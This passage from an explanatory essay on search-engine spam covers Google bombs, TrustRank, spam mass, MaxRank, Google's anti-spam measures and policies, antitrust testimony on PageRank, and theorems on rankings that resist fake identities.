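Adam Mathes, a college student, came across the method in 2001. His friend Ben Brown's page was the first Google result for "Internet rockstar", although the phrase appeared only in other people's links to the page. Mathes concluded that Google used the words of a link to judge what the target page was about, and asked readers of his blog to link to another friend's home page with the words "talentless hack". Grimmelmann writes that within a few weeks that page was the first result for the phrase. Brin and Page had described this use of link text in 1998, but Mathes worked it out by watching the search results.

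The best-known target was President George W. Bush. In late 2003, bloggers began linking to his official White House biography with the words "miserable failure", and it became the first result for that search. This took about 30 sites, according to Network Computing's *Google Won't Remove "Failure" Link To Bush*, or at most a few hundred links, according to Search Engine Watch. The Mail & Guardian reported that George Johnston, the programmer who started the campaign, was surprised at how easy it was.

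Such a small number of links could succeed because hardly any other pages competed for the phrase. Google (2007) noted that such pranks very rarely happened with common searches, which already have plenty of relevant pages. The biography was probably also well linked before the campaign began, so the bloggers only needed to link to it using the phrase.

The weakness here was in another part of the search engine, not in PageRank. PageRank's equation ignores the text of links, so a link that reads "miserable failure" passes on as much score as one that reads "official biography". Someone could understand the equation fully and still have no reason to expect a Google bomb.

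At first Google defended the result. According to Snopes, a spokesman argued in 2003 that it harmed no users, because a search for "miserable failure" had no obvious legitimate result to displace, and said that the company simply reflected "the opinion on the Web". By 2005 Google was calling the practice a prank. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer products, wrote that the company did not condone it but was reluctant to change results by hand.

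Google had held to this even when the result was far more offensive. In 2004 an antisemitic site was the first result for the search "jew". An activist asked people to link the word to a Wikipedia article instead, some neo-Nazi sites organised links in the other direction, and the campaign for Wikipedia eventually won. Google left the ranking alone and added a notice saying that it too was disturbed by the results, although it had been willing to intervene against SearchKing. Grimmelmann doubts the distinction between automatic results and the company's own preferences, since Google's programmers choose the criteria.

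In January 2007 Google introduced an automatic fix for Google bombs. The company said that fewer than a hundred were well known and that they had not been a high priority, but that too many people had taken the results for its own opinion. After the fix, searches for many of the phrases led to articles about the prank instead of to its target, though Google didn't claim to have caught every case.

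Cutts later explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that the fix had two parts. One program searches Google's entire index for signs of Google bombs. Because this is a large job, Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. A second program runs all the time and reduces the effect of the bombs the first one finds. A new bomb could therefore work until the next search of the index, and a known one could return if a later search failed to flag it.

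That happened with the word "failure". The links aimed at Bush now led to a White House page about the new president, Barack Obama, and in January 2009 that page was ranking for the word. Google ran the detection program again, and the page dropped out. Cutts acknowledged that press coverage had prompted the new run, but said that Google would not have changed anything by hand if the program had missed the bomb again. A reader replied that "white house failure" still brought up Obama's page. Some time later, Search Engine Land found that a search for "miserable failure" produced Bush again, this time in the panel of facts beside Google's results.

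## TrustRank and spam mass

A link farm would lose its power if the random jump stopped giving its pages a minimum score, as in the personalised rankings that PageRank's designers proposed in 1998. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) credited the designers with the idea and turned it into a method for the whole web. People have to decide which pages are good, but they need to check only a small number, called the trusted seeds.

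### How trust spreads

TrustRank relies on the observation that the owners of good pages seldom link to spam, since they have little reason to. Good pages can still end up linking to it, because some spammers post links on message boards or build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, with hidden links to spam. Any page that links to the documentation then passes score to the spam as well.

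TrustRank starts by choosing candidate pages for people to check. A useful seed leads to many other pages, so Gyöngyi and colleagues reverse every link in the web graph and calculate PageRank on the result. A page then scores highly if it links to many pages that link to many others. A person examines the top-scoring pages and keeps the good ones as seeds.

The ranking itself uses PageRank's equation with one change:

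p = cTᵀp + (1−c)d

The list d replaces the equal shares of 1/N. If there are s seeds, d contains 1/s for each seed and zero for every other page, so the imagined reader always jumps to a seed. The program starts from d and applies the rule 20 times. As in PageRank, trust shrinks with every link, and each page divides its trust among its links. The shrinking makes sense because confidence in a page should fall with its distance from one that somebody has checked. Dividing the trust is also reasonable, since people who put hundreds of links on a page have usually chosen them less carefully than people who put up a few.

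Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method on a web of seven pages, four good and three bad, with two of the good pages as seeds. The seeds score highest, at 0.18 and 0.15. But one of them links to a bad page, which scores 0.13 and so ranks above a good page with 0.12. The remaining good page has no incoming links and scores zero.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues ran a realistic test on the full August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, which they grouped into 31,003,946 sites. Many of the top candidate seeds were spam, because some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and so linked to a great many sites. Of the top 25,000 candidates, they kept about 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. They examined the top 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178. Each seed had to be controlled by an identifiable body, such as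 a government department, university or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

To measure the results, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total score. The first bucket held 86 sites and the last 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket and could use 748 of the 1,000. Of these, 613 were good and 135 were spam. They then sorted all the sites again by TrustRank, into buckets of the same sizes.

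Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth buckets. The top five TrustRank buckets contained virtually no spam. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank's advantage was much smaller further down the ranking. Across the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86% of the sample sites were good, against 82% in the sample as a whole. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this mattered little because such sites rank low anyway. The results also depend on one person's judgement, since Gyöngyi classified the sites alone after watching search companies' experts at work.

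In *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2007) added trust scores to an automatic spam detector that already used PageRank and link counts. On a collection of British websites from 2006, this raised the share of spam hosts caught from 35.9% to 53.9%, but it also raised the share of normal hosts wrongly flagged from 2.5% to 3.7%. On a collection from 2002, where the detector already caught 76.8% of the spam, adding trust scores raised this only to 78.6%.

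Simple counts could detect odd link patterns in many of the 2002 spam hosts, but in fewer of the 2006 ones. Trust scores therefore helped most where these patterns were missing. Comparing the two collections does not cleanly show change over time, because the 2006 labels also covered spam that did not depend on links.

### What happens to a farm

If no random jump lands on a farm's pages, the terms for random jumps drop out of the formula for the best farm, which leaves:

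p₀ = cλ / (1−c²)

With c = 0.85, the target scores about 3.06λ. This score does not depend on k, the number of boosting pages, so a farm with one boosting page does as well as a farm with a thousand. A farm with no outside links scores zero. Without the link back from the target, the target would score only 0.85λ.

A spammer has to obtain links from trusted sites, or from sites that trusted sites link to. These links are worth far more than in standard PageRank because all random jumps go to the seeds. With 178 seeds and 31 million sites, each seed receives about 26,000/N from random jumps alone. If a seed links to 50 sites, each link carries about 520/N. A spammer who obtains one of those links and adds a single boosting page can raise the target's score to about 1,600/N, more than three times what 1,000 boosting pages achieve in the standard ranking. Legitimate sites near the seeds also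 gain, so the target's rivals may have higher scores.

TrustRank makes spammers depend on somebody else's cooperation or carelessness, so a program alone can no longer carry out the attack. It does this by treating pages unequally. Theorems show that a ranking that treats all pages alike cannot fully resist fake identities. How much this protects a ranking depends on how hard it is to get links near the seeds. The AltaVista experiment could not measure that because, as in the IBM test with two trusted sites, spammers had not yet had a reason to attack the ranking.

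### Spam mass

A search engine can also calculate both versions of the score and compare them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a measure called relative spam mass, which they developed from their analysis of farms. The trusted version sets the random jump to zero for every page except some that are known to be good. If p is a page's ordinary PageRank and p̃ is its score in the trusted version, its relative spam mass is:

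(p − p̃) / p

A page's relative spam mass is the share of its score that disappears when unvetted pages lose their minimum score. Suppose a farm has 1,000 boosting pages and receives λ = 50/N from outside. Its target normally scores (0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 851) / 0.2775, or about 613, in units of 1/N. In the trusted version, where the farm's pages have no minimum score, the target scores 0.85 × 50 / 0.2775, or about 153. Its relative spam mass is therefore 460 / 613, or about 0.75.

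The table compares this farm with three other cases, on the assumption that the outside links carry the same score in both versions. This would be true if that score came entirely from known good pages.

| Target page | λ | Ordinary score | Trusted score | Relative mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page with no farm | 50 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 boosting pages | 0 | 460 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 boosting pages | 50 | 613 | 153 | 0.75 |
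| 1,000 boosting pages | 1,000 | 3,523 | 3,063 | 0.13 |

(Scores and λ are in units of 1/N.)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina applied the measure to the same August 2003 index. It flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites. They found that roughly 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large link farms, which implies that about 1,250 were wrongly flagged. The 95% figure covers only flagged sites, so it does not show how many farms the method missed.

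The last row of the table shows one kind of farm that it would miss. The target there scores almost six times as much as the one with λ = 50/N, but its relative mass is much lower because most of its score comes from outside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina acknowledge this weakness. A spammer can exploit it by buying links from established sites, which both raises the target's score and lowers its relative mass.

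Spam mass has an advantage over detectors that look for a farm's shape. Fetterly and colleagues had found that when unusually many pages have exactly the same number of links, they usually belong to a program-generated farm. Irregular farms escape this test, but spam mass can still catch them because it depends on where a page's score comes from, not on how the pages are arranged.

Another detector, by Zhang and colleagues, measures how much a group of pages amplifies the score it receives. In an alliance of two farms with 1,000 boosting pages each, the boosting pages pass a total score of 255/N to the two targets, which end up with a combined score of 1,702/N. The ratio is 6.7, close to the maximum of 1/(1−c) for any group. Irregular farms have high ratios too, but so do honest bloggers who often link to each other. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina therefore suggest using spam mass to find some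 of a farm's pages and the amplification test to find the other pages involved.

Groups of honest sites can also have a high spam mass. If none of the pages that give a site its score are on the list of known good pages, or reachable by links from one, the site loses its score in the trusted version of PageRank, just as a link farm does. Spam mass can distinguish spam from honest sites in overlooked parts of the web only if the list covers the web well.

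### Which seeds, and whose

TrustRank tends to favour the subjects with the most seeds. *Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison) shows this from TrustRank's equation. A page's TrustRank is an average of the scores it would get from each subject's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds. If 900 of 1,000 seeds are about sport and 100 are about image processing, the score from the sports seeds gets nine times the weight. A spammer who fools one sports site may then outrank honest pages about image processing. Spammers also have the most to gain from popular subjects.

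Wu and colleagues tested this on 65 million pages from 2001, with about 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory. The categories with the most seeds, including "Reference", "Regional" and "Games", dominated the trust scores of the top 50 pages. Even with so many seeds, about 80% of the pages could not be reached from them and scored zero.

Language can also restrict the choice of seeds. In the AltaVista experiment, Gyöngyi could not classify 43 of the 1,000 sample sites, mainly East Asian ones with no English translation. A checker cannot safely choose a site as a seed without being able to read it, so good sites in that language are less likely to receive trust.

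Topical TrustRank divides the seeds by subject, calculates a separate trust score from each group and adds the scores with equal weight. In an example with eight pages, ordinary TrustRank gives 0.085 to a page two links from the seeds and 0.060 to a page one link from the seed of a smaller subject. Topical TrustRank reverses the order, giving the first page 0.152 and the second 0.173.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on about 350,000 Swiss sites. A Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 sites that used spam techniques, and its directory provided 20,005 seeds in 20 subjects. The table shows how many of the listed spam sites remained in the top ten of 20 buckets.

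| Ranking | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds divided at random (average of ten trials) | 54.9 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with several refinements | 33 |

The random trials, which serve as a control, gave results from 46 to 74, so dividing the seeds by subject did better than every random division. The refinements included using 326 narrower subjects and dropping the less trusted half of each subject's seeds. Together they left 43% fewer spam sites than TrustRank, though this probably overstates the gain, because Wu and colleagues tried out the refinements on the same list of spam sites. They also acknowledge that equal weights increase spam in small subjects.

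A more serious problem is that the seeds may be spam. Wu and colleagues found 95 of the listed spam sites among their seeds. Becchetti and colleagues had to remove 21 known spam hosts from the directory listings they used as seeds for one British collection and 29 for the other. Editors may not recognise spam, or may list a site for its content despite the spam. A spammer can also take over a listed site by registering its domain after it expires, as the operators of private blog networks do. Gyöngyi and colleagues guarded against this by choosing only 178 sites with established owners. A short list covers less of the web, but Wu and colleagues had too many seeds to check by hand.

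### Learning from known spam

TrustRank does not use the spam that people find while checking candidate seeds. AntiTrustRank starts from known spam and passes distrust backwards to the pages that link to it. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) combines good and bad seeds in a method called MaxRank.

MaxRank ranks pages by modelling a reader who tries to avoid spam. In Fercoq's experiment, the reader pays 1 for each visit to a known spam page, earns 0.2 for each visit to a trusted page, and visits unlabelled pages for free. On any page, the reader may ignore some of the links for a fee, which rises with the share ignored and reaches 4 for ignoring them all. The reader may also rule out 11% of the web as destinations for random jumps. A program works out which choices give the lowest average cost. A page's rank is the share of time this reader spends on it, and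 the expected cost of starting from that page, relative to other pages, measures how suspicious it is.

Ignoring a link must carry a penalty. Otherwise, the reader would ignore every link to known spam, and the calculation would give no information about other pages. Because of this penalty, the reader keeps some links towards spam, and those links carry their own penalty, which makes the pages that contain them more suspicious.

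Fercoq tested MaxRank on a 2007 collection of 106 million British pages. With each method's threshold set to catch 80% of the spam, 87% of the pages MaxRank flagged were spam, compared with 30% for TrustRank and 13% for AntiTrustRank. MaxRank also multiplied most pages' scores by nearly the same factor, whereas TrustRank pushed many pages' scores close to zero.

These percentages overstate MaxRank's performance because they include the seeds, which made up about 70% of the labelled test set. If the seeds also included about 70% of the labelled spam, MaxRank could catch 80% by flagging the spam among its seeds and a third of the rest. TrustRank had no list of known spam, but AntiTrustRank did and performed worst, so the list cannot explain the whole difference. Fercoq also reports that MaxRank stayed precise beyond its seeds.

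MaxRank also gives spammers something new to exploit. A page's suspicion score depends only on its label, if it has one, and on where its links lead, which its owner controls. The owner of an undiscovered farm could make the target page look less suspicious by adding links from it to trusted pages, but the farm would lose the benefit of the target's links back. Fercoq's data cannot show whether spammers would accept that loss, because the pages predate the method by several years.

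Google's PageRank now appears to involve trusted pages too. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust litigation against Google, describes PageRank as a signal of "distance from a known good source" that feeds into a page quality score. The notes do not explain how Google chooses the sources or measures the distance, so the resemblance to TrustRank may be loose. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports that PageRank is only one element of that score.

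## Google's defences after the formula

TrustRank and spam mass change how much score each link carries, but both start from a set of links that anyone can add to. From 2005, Google also tried to decide which links should count. Most of the defences it has announced since then work outside PageRank's equation.

### The nofollow label

Google first acted against comment spam. Spammers' programs posted messages such as "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" under blog posts, with a link that drew some of the blog's score to the spammer's page. Such links raise a farm's outside score, λ, at almost no cost. Google announced in *Preventing comment spam* (2005) that it would give no credit to links marked rel="nofollow", a label in a page's code that readers don't see. Blog software could add the label to every link in a comment automatically. The label did not count against the linked page.

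Google's competitors also backed the label. According to eWeek, Microsoft planned to support it on its new blog service, and other backers included WordPress and LiveJournal. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, hoped that wide adoption would curb spam, but also noted fellow blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in case they reached a site without the label.

Pilgrim was right, because a program can post a hundred comments almost as easily as one, so a spammer can still profit if only one blog in a hundred leaves its links unlabelled. Google eventually closed the comments on its webmaster blog because most of them were off-topic or spam. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* took this as evidence that the label had failed. The label had not prevented comment spam, but a labelled comment can annoy a blog's readers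 without affecting any ranking, and nobody in this exchange measured the effect on rankings.

The label also gave site owners a new way to manipulate PageRank. Cutts gave the example in 2009 of a page with ten points of score to pass on (ignoring the damping factor) and ten links, five of them labelled. At first, Google calculated as if the labelled links did not exist, so the other five received two points each instead of one. Owners could therefore label links to their login or contact pages and send more score to the pages they wanted to promote. Google then changed the calculation to count labelled links when dividing a page's score. The five unlabelled links received one point each, and the other five points disappeared. Cutts revealed this more than a year after the change, and until then owners kept labelling links for a benefit that no longer existed.

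For years Google told site owners that labelled links played no part in ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Thoughts On Link Building Through Comment Spamming* quotes a statement that they "do not pass PageRank and are not used in our ranking algorithms". In 2019 Google began to treat the label as a hint, which it may ignore, so an outsider today cannot tell whether a labelled link counts.

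### Penguin and penalties

Site owners who buy links to rank higher have no reason to label them, so Google had to find those links itself. In April 2012 it launched Penguin, a program that demoted sites that appeared to break Google's rules, for example by taking part in link schemes. Google expected users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English searches. Penguin ran only periodically, so a site whose owner had removed the offending links could not recover until the next run, and the last gap between runs was nearly two years.

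Google's staff also imposed penalties by hand, as they had with J.C. Penney. Google calls these penalties manual actions. It notifies the site's owner through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and the owner can fix the problem and ask for a review.

Both kinds of penalty let competitors sabotage an innocent owner's site by buying bad links to it. In October 2012 Google introduced the disavow tool, which lets owners upload a list of links they want Google to ignore. Owners could then defend themselves, but they also became responsible for checking links they had never asked for.

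In September 2016 Google changed Penguin to run continuously. Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) describes it as one of more than 200 signals, alongside PageRank. Gary Illyes of Google wrote that Penguin now devalued spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site. Search Engine Land asked whether this meant Penguin acted on individual pages, and Google replied only that the effect was finer than whole sites and not limited to pages (*Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*).

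Ignoring bad links is fairer to the victims of sabotage, but it is a weaker deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of links costs $6, brings in $100 if Google counts it, and costs the buyer another $1,000 in lost business if Google demotes the site. The table shows the buyer's average profit.

| Chance that Google detects the links | If Google ignores them | If Google demotes the site |
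|---|---|---|
| 5% | $89 | $39 |
| 10% | $84 | −$16 |
| 50% | $44 | −$456 |
| 95% | −$1 | −$951 |

If Google demotes sites that buy links, buying stops being profitable once Google catches about 9% of the bought links. If Google merely ignores the links it catches, it has to catch 94%. Manual actions preserve some of the deterrent, but only for the sites that Google's staff examine.

The experiment by Van Goethem and colleagues does not settle whether Google ignores bought links or punishes them. Ignoring the links would explain why no site visibly gained on Google, but not why two sites fell there.

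The 2016 change also made Penguin harder to study. Previously, outsiders could compare rankings before and after a run. Illyes wrote that Google would no longer comment on future refreshes, so outsiders could no longer easily separate Penguin's effects from other causes of daily ranking changes.

### SpamBrain

An engineer who writes a spam rule by hand has to decide what spam looks like. SpamBrain, which Google has used since 2018, is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort sites into spam and non-spam. In December 2022 Google extended it to links. It said SpamBrain could now detect sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that any credit from those links would be lost.

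A classifier of this kind can combine many individually weak signs, which helps against the irregular link farms that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected sophisticated spammers to build. It has to keep learning, because spammers change their sites once the old ones stop working.

Google reported that SpamBrain found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as at its launch. These figures cannot show that searchers saw less spam, because they would rise whether SpamBrain improved or spammers built more sites, and they exclude the sites SpamBrain missed.

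Bevendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Few product reviews on the web contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews that ranked highly did. Pages with more of these links also tended to have simpler and more repetitive text. Google's updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but mostly for a short time. Over the year, affiliate spam in Google's results decreased somewhat, while the quality of the text declined on all three search engines.

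Google objected that product reviews are a narrow sample and do not reflect its results as a whole. This is a fair criticism, since commissions make reviews an unusually attractive target, but it doesn't explain why the improvements faded. An affiliate link also doesn't prove that a page is bad, and Bevendorff and colleagues found the line between useful content and spam increasingly blurred.

### The 2024 policies

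In March 2024 Google added three practices to its spam policies. One was buying an expired domain and filling it with low-value content to profit from the old site's standing, much as the operators of private blog networks do. Another was producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs write them.

The third, site reputation abuse, means placing third-party content on an established site so that it ranks higher because of the host's reputation. A newspaper might let an outside company run a discount coupon section under its web address. In call notes from the US Department of Justice, the Google engineer HJ Kim said the page quality score depends largely on the site rather than the particular search. A coupon page on a newspaper's site may therefore start with a quality score that it would take years to reach on its own.

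The spammer doesn't have to fake anything in such an arrangement, because the newspaper's reputation and the links to it are real and the newspaper agrees to the deal. TrustRank would offer no protection either, since a respected newspaper makes a good trusted seed.

At first, publishers could argue that a section of third-party content was legitimate if they supervised it. In November 2024 Google widened the policy to cover third-party content that exploits a site's standing, even if the host is closely involved. Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary source of income for news organisations. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual action could remove such a section from search results almost overnight.

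The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025, according to The Current, and in November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for the largest online platforms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) explains that the Act requires Google to offer publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission thought the anti-spam policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google called the investigation misguided.

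On 28 August 2026 Google partly gave way, and two days later manual actions for site reputation abuse stopped affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Stanciuc, citing Reuters, writes that the change was meant to settle the Commission's case. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares this to withdrawing a subsidy, because the section loses the benefit of the host's reputation but suffers no further penalty. For a coupon page with little standing of its own, the result may be much the same as under a manual action.

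Manual actions have no effect on European searches, so the same page can now rank differently in Berlin and in Boston. Google still notifies owners of these actions and has added mediation for some whose requests for review fail. It maintains that applying the law too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results.

The Commission and Google disagree about whether renting out part of a newspaper's site is misuse. A complete description of the algorithm would not settle that, because neither side disputes what the ranking system computes.

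Google continues to revise its automatic defences. It released a spam update in August 2025 and three more by August 2026. The latest reached every language and region on 18 August, and Rijo notes that Google published no blog post with it and added no new category of spam. The March update came three days before a broader change to Google's ranking, so a site owner whose traffic fell that week could not easily tell which change had caused the drop.

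### PageRank in the present system

Most of what outsiders know about PageRank's current role comes from an antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought against Google. In 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Engineers had to give evidence about how the system works, but the public versions of the exhibits omit many details.

Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, testified in October 2023 that the search engine keeps a list of the pages containing each word (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). When a search has several words, Google goes down their lists to find pages that appear on all of them. Millions of pages may match, too many to examine, so Google sorts the lists to put pages that are probably good near the top and stops when it has tens of thousands. Nayak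 said that Google had sometimes used PageRank for this sorting in the past.

Google then scores those tens of thousands of pages and keeps a few hundred. Nayak said the many signals used at this stage include PageRank signals and signals for a page's topic and the searcher's location. Another is Navboost, which records what people clicked on after each search over the previous 13 months. Machine learning systems then adjust the scores of the remaining pages.

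PageRank therefore has much of its effect before the most sophisticated parts of the system process a page. A useful page with few links could drop out early, and the later systems mostly could not bring it back, although one of them, RankEmbed, can also retrieve pages itself.

According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google combines over 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level ones, such as quality. PageRank is one of the factors in quality. The top-level signals are weighted sums of the logarithms of the raw signals.

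If PageRank enters the quality score in this way, the logarithm greatly reduces the reward for a bigger farm. A farm of 1,000 boosting pages, which multiplies its target's PageRank by about 3,000, adds 8.0 to the natural logarithm. Joining a second farm of the same size nearly doubles the target's PageRank but adds only 0.6. A spammer would probably do better to spend the money on another signal.

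The calculation uses the original PageRank, whereas Kim described the current version as a distance from a known good source. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called it "a key quality signal" in its ruling on remedies, so PageRank still matters, but nobody outside Google knows how much weight it has or how much a page would gain from a higher score.

### Other votes to manipulate

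Google's other signals have their own weaknesses. Nayak and Kim both recalled content farms, businesses that published huge numbers of cheap articles to attract searchers and show them advertisements. Kim said they paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands on each topic. One of Google's signals depended partly on how many other pages linked to a page, and these large sites could score well on it. In response, Google set up a page quality team in about 2008, and its engineers developed new signals. Kim added that people still complain about quality and that AI has made the problem worse.

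Clicks, like links, are a proxy for a page's quality. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* quotes a 2016 presentation in which a Google engineer wrote, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The system recorded how people reacted to each page. Google has since added language models that analyse text far better, but it still uses Navboost. Spammers can fake clicks as well as links, and Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users.

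Nayak also said that Google retires signals, sometimes because a better one is available and sometimes because the web has changed so much that the old one no longer works well. A ranking signal can therefore become less useful over time, although a mathematical proof about PageRank is as valid now as it was in 1998.

### Open to engineers, closed to spammers

Google's engineers highly value understanding their signals. Kim said that almost all of them were "hand-crafted", meaning that engineers study the data, choose a curve and set its thresholds. They worked this way so that they would know what to fix when something broke. Kim thought this gave Google an advantage over Microsoft, whose search engine relied more on complex machine learning that was hard to repair. Google even tries to break the output of one of its language model systems into components that engineers can follow.

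Google's engineers understood the signal that content farms exploited, but the farms still became a huge problem. Their understanding did help them find the fault and design a replacement. This is some of the best evidence in PageRank's history that understanding a system helps protect it, though it helps more with repair than with prevention.

Kim and Nayak were not neutral witnesses. Both calls were held for Google's own expert, and Google's lawyers took part. Their account of carefully designed signals that outsiders could reverse engineer supported Google's argument that competitors could easily copy its work if the court made it share data. No independent test compares how quickly Google and Microsoft repair their rankings.

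Google wants to keep the same signals obscure to everyone else. In slides, it told staff to discuss the use of clicks in search only with people who needed to know and would keep quiet about it. The company's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, later said in a statement for its appeal in the antitrust case that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity." Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* quotes the statement.

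Reid was objecting to an order about spam scores. In September 2025 the court decided that Google must give qualified competitors some information about the pages in its index, including each page's spam score, so that those competitors would not waste resources on worthless sites. The court did not require Google to share its quality and popularity signals. A page's current PageRank also remains secret.

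The order does not require Google to explain how it calculates the spam scores, but the scores alone could help a spammer who obtained them. Someone who runs a thousand sites could compare those with high and low scores, work out what identified some as spam, and build the next thousand differently. Reid warned that a leak from one of the competitors was realistic because the data would be so valuable.

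The court tried to limit the risk. Competitors must meet data security standards, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires them to qualify again every year, partly to keep out companies that only pretend to compete. Each competitor gets the index data only once, so the list of spam scores will become less useful to both honest competitors and spammers as new sites replace old ones.

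## Theorems on which rankings can resist fake identities

Like Google, many systems for scoring people or products rely on obscurity. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many have no protection except secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious. He compares this to cryptography before the modern era, when people used a patchwork of techniques with little formal understanding of their security. The alternative is to model the attacker mathematically and prove a limit on what an attack can achieve.

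Most of these theorems concern the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many accounts or pages that appear independent. A link farm is a Sybil attack on PageRank. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that nobody can prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The web has no such authority, but designers can still try to build a ranking in which fake identities don't benefit the people who create them.

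### Copying the whole network

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a ranking that treats all participants alike cannot resist fake identities unless it is trivial, such as one that gives everybody the same score.

The result depends on definitions set out in *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), lectures based on a textbook chapter that Friedman co-wrote. A reputation function gives each member of a network a score based on how much the members say they trust each other. It is symmetric if renaming the members doesn't change their scores. An attacker may replace its single identity with a group, create any trust links within the group, and divide the trust it receives from others among the group in any way that keeps the total the same. A function is value-sybilproof if no identity in the group can ever score more than the attacker did alone. It is rank-sybilproof if the attacker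 can never use such a group to catch up with a member who ranked higher.

In the proof, the attacker copies the entire network by creating a double of every member. The doubles link to each other exactly as the originals do, and no links join the two halves. Swapping the halves changes only the names, so a symmetric function has to give each double the same score as its original. The attacker's double of the top-ranked member therefore ties for first place.

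In the three-page web, where A scored 0.486, B 0.464 and C 0.05, the owner of C can add three pages that copy A, B and C. Each score halves because there are twice as many pages, so A and its double both get 0.243. C's owner now has a page that ties for first place, although nobody has added a link to C. If the owner adds one more page that links to A's double, the double moves ahead of A.

Nobody is likely to copy the real web, but Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, even if attackers can add only one identity. So for every non-trivial symmetric ranking, there is some network in which an attacker can improve their rank with a single fake identity.

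Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) object in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that this definition of resistance is very strong, because it rules out any gain in rank by anyone. A ranking that doesn't meet the definition could still limit attackers to negligible gains.

PageRank does not limit them that tightly. Hopcroft and Sheldon cite a second paper by Cheng and Friedman, from 2006, for the finding that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one partner page and dropping its other links. This is consistent with the formulas for link farms, in which linking back to the farm multiplies the target's score by 3.6. How many places a page rises depends on how the scores are spread. If, for illustration, halving a page's score doubles the number of pages above it, a 3.6-fold gain would move a page from millionth place to about 280,000th.

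### Starting from a trusted page

The copying argument fails if the ranking measures reputation from a chosen starting point, because the ranking still measures from the original even if an attacker copies it. Cheng and Friedman proved that some rankings of this kind are sybilproof. TrustRank uses the same idea in practice.

One such rule, max-flow, scores each member by the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the starting point, when no link can carry more than the trust placed in it. Any trust that reaches an attacker's fake identities has to come through links the attacker already had, so no fake identity can score more than the attacker did alone. This makes max-flow value-sybilproof.

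It is not rank-sybilproof, because an attacker can use fake identities to lower a rival's score. Suppose the starting point places 3 units of trust in the attacker and 2 in a rival, and the attacker places 2 in the rival. The rival scores 4 and the attacker 3. The attacker splits into two identities. One keeps all the incoming trust, and the other, which nobody trusts, keeps the link to the rival. The rival's score falls to 2 while the attacker still has 3.

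PathRank, which ranks members by their shortest distance from the starting point, passes both tests. An attacker can't lengthen the shortest path to a closer rival, because that path doesn't run through the attacker. Fake identities can't shorten the attacker's own path either.

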